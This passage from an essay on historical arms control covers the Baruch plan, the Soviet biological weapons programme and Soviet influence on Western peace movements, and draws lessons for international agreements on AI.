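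Part of the design rested on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that it would be hard to use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that other scientists soon called the idea impractical and that later experience has not supported it.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private firms. His main addition was punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure". The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to stop them from using the veto to protect a violator. He warned that a state seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

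Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that the veto did not matter because, if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the council decided.

Wallace was right about the military side, but Moscow had political grounds for objecting. The United States and its friends dominated the council, and without a Soviet veto they could have given UN authority to an attack on the Soviet Union. American officials had wanted their own veto when they negotiated the UN Charter, because they would not let the council send American forces into action without American consent.

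### Gromyko's counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on June 19, proposing a convention that would ban atomic weapons and oblige states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would pass laws to punish violators, and two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to check compliance. The plan kept the veto. Six weeks later, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he called the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

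The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov cabled Stalin on November 7 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. In the later talks, however, the Soviets would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants. Wu quotes the commission's complaint that the Soviet position "virtually ignored" hidden plants.

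On December 30 the commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto. The vote had little effect, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. But it showed how few votes Moscow could count on in any international authority. The talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

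### Who gives up an advantage first

The two plans had similar stated goals but put the concessions in opposite orders.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | States adopt a treaty, and the Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | States sign a ban on atomic weapons |
| **Next** | The Authority takes over mines and plants in stages, with free access for inspectors | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
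| **Last** | Once control works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its know-how | States agree on a system of inspection and control |
| **If the process stops halfway** | Moscow has revealed its resources, and Washington still has its bombs | Washington has no bombs, and Moscow still has its army and its secrecy |

Under the sequence the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would first have had to give up information, which a state cannot take back. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about the country. Inspectors could have provided the information those planners lacked.

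Wallace used a card game to explain the point to President Truman. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave early having given up very little. The feature predated Baruch's plan, since the Acheson–Lilienthal report had also made control of raw materials the first step.

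The United States promised to dispose of its bombs once the safeguards protected everyone, but it never said when that would be. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

The Soviet proposal, which put a ban on the bomb before an agreement on control, would have left the United States vulnerable instead. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would face those armies without its main weapon and with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Soviet negotiators themselves recognized that a ban could not guarantee a second agreement on control.

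Truman wrote to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" before being sure that others could not arm. In October, Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament", which is the third realist objection almost word for word.

This is a commitment problem, and it can arise even if both governments fear nuclear war. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 3 under joint control and 2 in an arms race. A state that gives up its advantage while the other keeps its own gets 0, and the other gets 5. If the states move in turn, then once the first has made its concession, the second gets 5 by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it. Whichever state has to go first can foresee this, so it refuses, and both end up with 2.

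If the first state sees a chance *r* that the other will keep its promise, going first is worth 3*r* and refusing is worth 2, so it should go first only if *r* is above two-thirds. Refusing leads to an arms race, and a common danger makes that race worse. If both states valued the race at 1 instead of 2, *r* would only have to be above one-third. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman propose, the second state would rather finish the exchange than cheat, so the order would matter only if the first state doubted this.

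Acheson's committee hoped to solve the problem by carrying out the plan in stages. Each side would risk a little at a time, and the process would stop if the first stage revealed bad faith. This works when the steps are small and roughly equal, but under the 1946 plan the Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy early, while the main American concession would have come at the end. The consultants had disliked writing stages into their report because they thought implying distrust of other nations was bad tactics.

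### Whether either government wanted an agreement

Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway finds evidence in Soviet cables that Moscow followed the negotiations closely, but warns that this does not mean Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-looking alternative to Baruch's plan served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

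Gromyko's recollection came late, but it agrees with other evidence. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control and opposed having foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Soviet sources are much thinner than American ones, so nobody can say with confidence how Moscow would have answered a better offer.

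The scientists behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report seem to have believed that their plan could work, but by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up any hope it had of Soviet acceptance and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Wu finds that American planners had paid little attention to what the Soviet Union might accept.

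Their confidence came partly from a bad forecast. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It took four. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the passage published by Atomic Archive, was more realistic. It acknowledges that international control would end the American monopoly sooner, but adds that the monopoly would inevitably end anyway. By overestimating how long the monopoly would last, Groves made giving it up look like a larger sacrifice than it was.

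An arms race endangered both countries, but neither government seems to have feared one enough to risk going first. Most American policymakers expected to stay ahead, and Stalin apparently thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. The case is therefore not a clean test of whether two states that share a fear can cooperate.

### What the failure supports

Realists argue that no drafting could have saved the plan, because the American and Soviet governments wanted incompatible things in Europe and Asia and each put its own security first. The evidence about Stalin supports this reading. It also suggests that the plan's terms were not the only cause of its failure, because a version that restored the veto and set a fixed date for American disarmament would still have required inspectors, whom Stalin did not want.

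But the terms gave him an easy reason to refuse, so Washington never found out whether he would have refused a fairer offer. Wu describes a missed opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control authority take some decisions by majority vote. The Americans could have asked which decisions Moscow had in mind, but the argument stayed on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed, and doubt that better policymaking would have been enough to prevent it.

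The other two objections fit this case less well. Moscow used the talks for propaganda, but so did Washington. The appeal to a common danger did not lead to unilateral restraint, and both bomb programs continued throughout the negotiations. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

The superpowers later agreed to limits on nuclear weapons, so the failure of the 1946 plan does not show that rivals can never limit a dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. By then neither had a monopoly to give up. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws a similar lesson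 from the later SALT agreements on strategic weapons.

### From the bomb to AI

Boudreaux and colleagues also conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to find AI proposals just as unfair if those proposals lock in one country's technological advantage. An equal slowdown from today's positions would lock in the American lead over China, and an offer to relax chip controls only after inspections would repeat the sequence the United States proposed in 1946.

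Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a different lesson, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. However, work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which Hatz cites, revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for emerging technologies.

Most differences between atomic energy and AI make an agreement on AI harder. States controlled atomic energy in its first decades, whereas private companies lead AI development and knowledge of it is widespread. AI is also useful across the whole economy, so separating dangerous uses from harmless ones may be even more difficult than it was with uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little extra advantage once a state can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which its advantage levels off. The mutual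 vulnerability that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible might therefore never develop with AI.

They also expect accidents to be harder to prevent with AI because AI, unlike a bomb, is a complex, adaptive system. Truman could treat keeping his bombs as a safe fallback if the talks failed. A government that might lose control of its own AI should value racing at less than the 2 in the calculation above, so it should be willing to cooperate even with a smaller chance that its rival will keep its word. But this requires the government to believe in the danger, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the accident risks of AI can seem theoretical or fantastic. Both governments knew in 1946 what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and neither was willing to go first.

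## America's renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, though not nuclear ones, without waiting for any other state to do the same. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This case is the strongest historical support for the realist claim that rivals exploit restraint.

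Nixon's order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. It limited American work to defence, such as immunization, but still allowed research into offensive uses that defenders needed to understand.

### A treaty without inspectors

Diplomats had always negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to the U.S. Congress, explains that American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. States signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling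 or transferring biological weapons, but gives nobody the right to inspect a suspected plant.

Moscow had already decided to break the treaty when it signed. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of a programme that had existed since 1928. The United States was destroying its own stocks at the time. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, and Soviet leaders signed the 1972 treaty with that intention.

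### Biopreparat

Much of the new programme operated under the name Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. Zilinskas (2016) describes how it worked in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Soviet Union's large industry making drugs and dietary supplements with microbes gave Biopreparat a believable cover, but the organisation reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or more resistant to drugs than natural strains. The Soviet state gave this work a higher secrecy classification than its nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal.

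Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for wartime and could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history of the programme in 2012. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of that book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the programme's total staff over 65 years at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers.

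### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody had replaced it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machines ran as usual for several hours. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

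Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. American intelligence analysts soon suspected the military. Wampler and Blanton (2001) report in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that the analysts went back to satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted their conclusion. As late as 1989, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

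Meselson later helped prove that account false. Moscow let his team into the city in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the first week of April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of those 60 lived and regularly worked elsewhere, but had started military reserve classes at an army base inside the strip on Monday, April 2. In the days before people began falling ill, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. Farther out on the same line, sheep and cattle died in six villages up to 50 kilometres away.

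The team identified 66 deaths. The Russian government's list for compensating families has 68 names. The team excluded three of them because later examination of tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who put the toll at about 105, but consider the true number unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

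The Sverdlovsk leak gave other governments their best chance to expose the programme, but they could not. The treaty permitted defensive research, and some scientists pointed out that such research could also have caused a leak. Without access to the site, Washington had strong suspicions but no proof for more than a decade.

### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Proof of the programme came from insiders who defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief and defected in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan.

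The Soviet government kept lying after Pasechnik left. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the foreign ministry proposed in January 1990 to share a little information with Washington. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the ministry backed down. In May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. In August the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the line "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow, without success, to close the programme. During the same years Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to far-reaching limits on nuclear and conventional arms.

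Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, became Russia's first president. In February 1992 he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and in May he said so publicly. That September Russia signed an agreement to give American and British visitors access to the defence ministry's biological sites. Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks on the details until they ended in 1996, and the ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

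### Why Moscow cheated

The Russian government still keeps the records of the original decision secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many former Biopreparat scientists, but none had a high enough clearance to know what the top leaders had discussed. Every account of Soviet motives is therefore partly a reconstruction.

One motive for the Soviet programme was disbelief that the United States had given up biological weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American germ weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Biopreparat scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks many military scientists and planners may have believed this, but that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence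 never located the supposed American programme. Some officials probably found the claim useful without believing it.

The United States also encouraged Soviet suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

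Accounts differ on whether American disinformation influenced the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, since false reports might have enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have pursued anyway. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and scientists. He also noted that Central Committee papers contain no mention of the American messages, but those papers date from 1986 onward, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

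Zilinskas puts more weight on two men who stood to gain from the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology. The field had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose influence led the state to ban the teaching of genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ weapons programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both men were helped by a claim that the Americans were secretly using genetic engineering to make weapons.

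Much of the pressure for the Soviet programme seems to have come from a scientist seeking research funds and a general protecting his directorate. This is awkward for realism, which treats a state as a single actor. Realists can reply that it makes a treaty riskier for the other party, because a leader may promise sincerely and still be unable to make his own generals comply. According to Yeltsin, the head of the KGB had the Sverdlovsk production plant scrapped after the accident, but the military moved the work elsewhere. When Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, the officials who had run it kept their posts.

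The lack of inspections made cheating easier, and Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the Soviet decision. Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own innocence. Nixon's order allowed some research on offensive uses, which outsiders could not easily distinguish from a weapons project. Soviet inspectors in American laboratories might not have changed Brezhnev's mind, but they would have made Smirnov's claim much harder to sustain.

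### Whether American restraint caused the Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had reasons to expand its programme before Nixon renounced biological weapons. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff's description of a secret August 1967 decree that reviewed the large American programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. American restraint did not provoke the later Soviet cheating, though it also failed to stop it. If Moscow wanted germ weapons both when the Americans had them and after they gave them up, it behaved like a player in the prisoner's dilemma, whose best move is to defect whatever the other player does.

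The American renunciation may have come closer to ending the Soviet programme than the outcome suggests. By the late 1960s the old programme was so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened the officers who wanted to close it. Smirnov and Ovchinnikov won the argument partly by saying that the American closure was a trick, and the FBI's double agent was telling Moscow the same thing. A more consistent American signal might have helped those officers, though the evidence is too thin to say that it would have been enough.

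### What the Soviet Union gained

By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. But the stockpile still consisted of older strains without genetic modification, almost two decades after Moscow launched the programme to replace them. The delivery systems were sprayers for medium bombers and small bomblets for aircraft to drop, and neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, although others have reported one.

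The Soviet weapons could have done terrible harm in Europe or China. Zilinskas argues that NATO countries were badly prepared for them and that Soviet planners may have imagined using plague or smallpox against the survivors of a nuclear war. Doing so in the United States required a means of delivery that the programme apparently never perfected. According to the Bangor Daily News report on the 2012 history, Soviet leaders also seem to have been divided over how and when to use the weapons.

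Secrecy also meant that the weapons were of no use to Moscow in peacetime and could only have surprised an enemy in a war, which never came. A state can deter or threaten a rival only with weapons the rival knows about, and Moscow could not reveal these without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

The programme also endangered Soviet citizens. People died at Sverdlovsk, and a test near the Aral Sea in the early 1970s released smallpox, which infected a scientist on a research ship and spread to others, several of whom died. The leadership continued the programme despite both accidents. After Sverdlovsk, the military moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton report that the new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk.

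### Cheap and costly restraint

The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it had given up so little. The risk a state takes by showing restraint depends on how much worse off a rival's cheating would leave it than if it had kept racing. An American review before the 1969 decision had concluded that germ weapons offered no compelling military advantage. The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so a germ arsenal added little.

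In the prisoner's dilemma table, a state that shows restraint while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2. Now suppose that germ weapons add nothing to American security, because nuclear weapons already do the same job. The American payoffs become:

| | Moscow restrains | Moscow races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 3 | 2 |
| **Washington races** | 3 | 2 |

Washington would still prefer Moscow to show restraint, but its own choice makes no difference to the result. If the programme then costs any money or risks any accidents, Washington does better by closing it, so Nixon had reason to do so even if he was certain that Brezhnev would cheat.

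Those numbers represent what Washington believed, and germ weapons were more useful than it implied. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret American field trials had already shown that these weapons could kill on a mass scale. It suggests that Nixon was misleading poorer countries so that they would not seek a "poor man's atomic bomb". Even then, the United States would have given up little, since a nuclear power benefits when others have no inexpensive substitute for its arsenal. America's European allies, within range of Soviet bombers, faced more of the danger, but they mainly needed vaccines and ways to detect an attack, both of which the treaty allowed.

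### What realists must show about AI

The Soviet case is good evidence that a great power will sign a ban it has already decided to break, and that it can hide a huge violation for most of two decades, but it offers little evidence that the violator gains much. It supports realist arguments about AI only if cheating on an AI agreement would be as easy as cheating on the biological weapons ban was, and would benefit the cheater far more.

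Realists must first show that China could hide a forbidden AI project the way Moscow hid Biopreparat. A germ weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, and the convention had no inspectors. An AI agreement might have inspectors, and the largest AI projects need a lot of compute, so much depends on whether other states could detect cheating in time. The failed talks of the 1990s give realists some support, because they show how a government can agree to inspections and then prevent them.

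Realists must also show that restraint in AI would harm the United States. When the country gave up biological weapons in 1969, its nuclear weapons made up for the loss. If Fearon is right that AI will not defeat a nuclear deterrent, those weapons would still protect it from the worst military consequences if a rival cheated, though not from economic or political ones. But if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence brings complete dominance, nothing would make up for falling behind. The Soviet record cannot settle how harmful restraint would be, because that depends on what AI can do and how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

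Finally, the secret project must produce something its makers can control. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the accident at Sverdlovsk harmed people in and around one city. An AI system that escaped from a secret laboratory might spread much farther. A government that took this risk seriously would have less reason to cheat, but a state that kept its promise could still suffer from its rival's accident. The Soviet leadership built a larger plant even though it knew that its programme had killed dozens of its citizens. This counts against the hope, held by supporters of the shared-risk framing, that governments will hold back from a technology that endangers their own people.

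## Soviet efforts to influence Western peace movements, 1977 to 1983

While it was hiding its germ weapons, the Soviet Union also tried to turn Western opinion against two American weapons, the neutron warhead and a new generation of missiles for Europe. Huge crowds of Europeans protested against them, and some of the protest groups took Soviet money or advice. This is the main historical case for one version of the second realist objection, that a rival can exploit an appeal to common danger by influencing the other country's public.

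People who say that Moscow was behind the peace movement usually combine four claims: that Soviet officials tried to influence the movement, that they reached it, that they changed its size or message, and that through it they changed Western policy. The evidence is very strong for the first two, mixed for the third, and weak for the fourth, except perhaps in the case of the neutron weapon.

### The neutron weapon and NATO's missiles

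The neutron weapon was a small nuclear warhead that gave off less heat and blast than others and killed mainly by radiation. According to Nehring and Ziemann's *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (2011), American officials thought their existing nuclear weapons in Europe were too powerful to use in battle and therefore poor deterrents. A neutron warhead could stop Soviet tanks with less damage to the surrounding area. The Washington Post revealed plans for the weapon in June 1977. A month later Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, attacked it in his party's newspaper under a headline asking whether humanity was going mad. Protests spread, and in April 1978 President Carter postponed production.

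The dispute over missiles began with the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. On December 12, 1979, NATO responded with its "dual-track" decision. It offered to negotiate limits while preparing to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands from 1983 if the talks failed. The Soviet Union wanted to prevent this deployment while keeping its own missiles.

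### How Moscow ran the campaigns

The Soviet campaigns used both propaganda and active measures. In *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), American officials defined propaganda as the presentation of a government's own view, and active measures as deceptive, often covert operations that try to manipulate what people or governments think and do.

American intelligence agencies described the Soviet chain of command in the CIA's *The Peace Movement in Western Europe*, a classified estimate of May 25, 1982. The Politburo approved the main policies and themes. Below it, the KGB and two departments of the Communist Party's Central Committee directed the work. The International Department, the more important department for this purpose, dealt with foreign Communist parties and with front organizations, which appear independent but take direction or money from a state or party.

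The largest of these fronts was the World Peace Council in Helsinki, which had 135 national affiliates. State Department analysts traced its finances in a June 1982 paper that is now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). Soviet factories and collective farms held special shifts and gave the day's wages to a Soviet Peace Fund, usually because the authorities required it. The fund sent money to Helsinki, and the affiliates spent their share on newspaper advertisements, mimeograph machines and travel to the council's events. In May 1982 Vadim Zagladin, the International Department's deputy head, told an Austrian newspaper that the fund's money supported peace committees in the West.

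Most Western Communist parties had very few voters but long experience of organizing protests. Soviet officials gave the Dutch party's leaders guidance, sometimes without other members' knowledge. In early 1982 two Central Committee officials told senior members of another Western party that this was the critical year for stopping the missiles. They also offered to help with propaganda playing down events in Poland, where the government had just imposed martial law.

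Some of the covert work was clumsy. In November 1981 a Norwegian newspaper cited a document that supposedly proved American plans to use nuclear weapons against Norway. According to the CIA's *Peace Movement* (1982), the document was a doctored version of a NATO paper stolen twenty years earlier, and the original contained no such plans. In Denmark, Soviet officials used a journalist to pass money to a peace group they favoured. The Danish government publicized the affair in the winter of 1981–82 and also expelled the Soviet embassy's second secretary for infiltrating peace groups. According to a chronology in the Reagan Library, Switzerland expelled a correspondent of the Soviet news agency Novosti for similar reasons in April 1983.

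Nobody knows how much Moscow spent. The best-known figure, $100 million for the campaign against the neutron weapon, comes from an undated CIA report, *Soviet Involvement in the West European Peace Movement*. The report calculates that the American government would have to spend more than this to duplicate the campaign. Later writers have repeated the number as Soviet spending, but it is an estimate at American prices, not a record of payments.

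Direct subsidies to protesters were probably much smaller. In November 1982 CIA analysts found no sign of major Soviet financial contributions. Soviet and East German officials often paid for transport and printing, but non-Communist groups paid for most of the larger rallies. Even the campaign against the neutron weapon, which the analysts thought Communists had generally dominated, relied mainly on fund-raising events and individual donations.

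### The Krefeld Appeal

The most successful Communist initiative was a West German petition, the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980. The German Peace Union, a small party that East Germany's ruling party financed and controlled, organized the petition. In the spring of 1980 the union rented the largest hall of Krefeld's Seidenweberhaus, months before its board officially decided to hold a meeting there. Josef Weber, one of the union's directors, later signed the lease as a private individual, so the union did not appear as the host.

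About a thousand invited guests attended. Weber had recruited two people who were clearly not Communist officials: Petra Kelly, a leader of the new Green Party, and Gert Bastian, a general who had just left command of a tank division. They attracted environmentalists and more conservative voters whom earlier Communist petitions had not reached. The organizers claimed more than a million signatures by the spring of 1982. Weber kept the lists in his office and let nobody inspect them, so the true number is uncertain.

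The *Krefelder Appeal* (1980) is a good guide to what Moscow wanted. In the English translation from German History in Documents and Images, the signatories demand a policy that rejects an arms build-up turning central Europe into an American "nuclear weapons platform", puts disarmament before deterrence, and develops the West German army accordingly, but none of these demands concerns the Soviet SS-20 missile.

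People could sign the appeal for good reasons without knowing who had organized it. Kelly and Bastian withdrew from the initiative in January 1984, but Bastian still denied that Communists had controlled it and argued for more cooperation with them. The organizers deceived people about the appeal's origin and the balance of its demands, but it doesn't follow that the signatories' fear of nuclear war came from East Berlin.

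### The American estimate of May 1982

The estimate of May 1982 is valuable because it was written with access to secret intelligence, for a government that wanted the missiles in place. It nevertheless concluded that "the roots of the peace movement are indigenous". It attributed the movement's growth to the collapse of arms control talks, the missile decision itself, American rearmament, and statements from Washington that many Europeans found warlike. It also pointed to a generation with no memory of the early Cold War.

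The CIA and the other agencies called Soviet efforts an important factor in how quickly and effectively opponents of nuclear weapons mobilized after December 1979. Soviet officials and local Communists had supplied organization, money and advice. This help had the most effect in the Netherlands and West Germany, and less in Britain, Italy, Scandinavia and France. By 1982, however, the movement had enough momentum to remain a political force without Soviet help.

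The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Marine Corps disagreed. They thought support for the movement centred on left-wing minorities whose position and activity gave them unusual influence over weak coalition governments. They believed that Soviet direction had given the movement much of its impetus and anti-American colour, and that Moscow, working through Communist parties and fronts, was largely responsible for getting the non-Communist groups to act together. The Navy and Air Force intelligence chiefs joined them only on a narrower point, doubting that most West German youth held far-left views.

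The polls in the estimate are evidence against the dissenters' view of how broad support was. In February 1982, 36 percent of Britons opposed the missiles unconditionally, and 41 percent would accept them only if arms talks were in progress or had failed. The West German figures were 39 and 41 percent. In the Netherlands in December 1981, 52 percent opposed the missiles unconditionally, and 40 percent would accept them only on those conditions. Even in France, which was not due to receive any, 30 percent opposed stationing them in Western Europe.

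Public opinion also did not closely match the agencies' judgments of Soviet success. Unconditional opposition was only three points higher in West Germany, where the agencies thought the Soviet campaign had worked best, than in Britain, where they thought it had achieved less. The dissenters could still be right about coordination, because polls measure sympathy rather than the work of organizing marches.

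One result supports them on the importance of the message. More than 70 percent of Belgians opposed the missiles when pollsters didn't mention the SS-20, compared with 52 percent of those told about it. Keeping the SS-20 out of public discussion, which was one of Moscow's aims, could therefore affect opinion. According to the estimate, Soviet officials pressed West Berlin's Communist party to stop demonstrators from also criticizing Soviet missiles.

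The majority's forecasts were fairly accurate. They thought the West German movement was too weak to stop deployment on its own, though turmoil among the Social Democrats might cause long delays, and that deployment in the Netherlands was very unlikely. West Germany took the missiles, and the Netherlands never completed its deployment. The Defense Intelligence Agency's director correctly predicted that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's party would move toward the protesters. The director also expected Schmidt to accept a postponement, but Schmidt lost office in the autumn of 1982, before the decision was due.

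### Where the campaign backfired

The exposure of the Danish payments turned people against the groups Moscow had meant to help. Many non-Communists resigned from them, and suspicion spread to peace groups across Scandinavia. Around the same time, a Soviet submarine ran aground in Swedish waters. Both episodes discredited Moscow's proposal for a Nordic nuclear-weapon-free zone.

The movements also became harder to steer as they grew. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, which had led the huge Amsterdam demonstration of November 1981, began to criticize Soviet missiles and support Poland's Solidarity union. In May 1982 one of its officials went to a religious peace congress in Moscow intending to raise Soviet arms policy and human rights. When the organizers refused to let him speak, he walked out and spoke to the Western press.

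The most serious trouble was in East Germany. The government had praised the Western peace movement, and at first it tolerated a small one at home, expecting it to criticize NATO. But young East Germans, who could watch the Western protests on television, also criticized Soviet weapons and the militarization of their own schools. On February 13, 1982, about 1,500 of them marched to a ruined church in Dresden. In another 1982 paper, State Department analysts called the march the country's first unauthorized peace demonstration. In March the state banned the movement's badge, "Swords into Plowshares", although its image came from a Soviet statue at the United Nations. An East German minister admitted to the American ambassador that party leaders feared an opposition like Solidarity.

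### The historians' dispute

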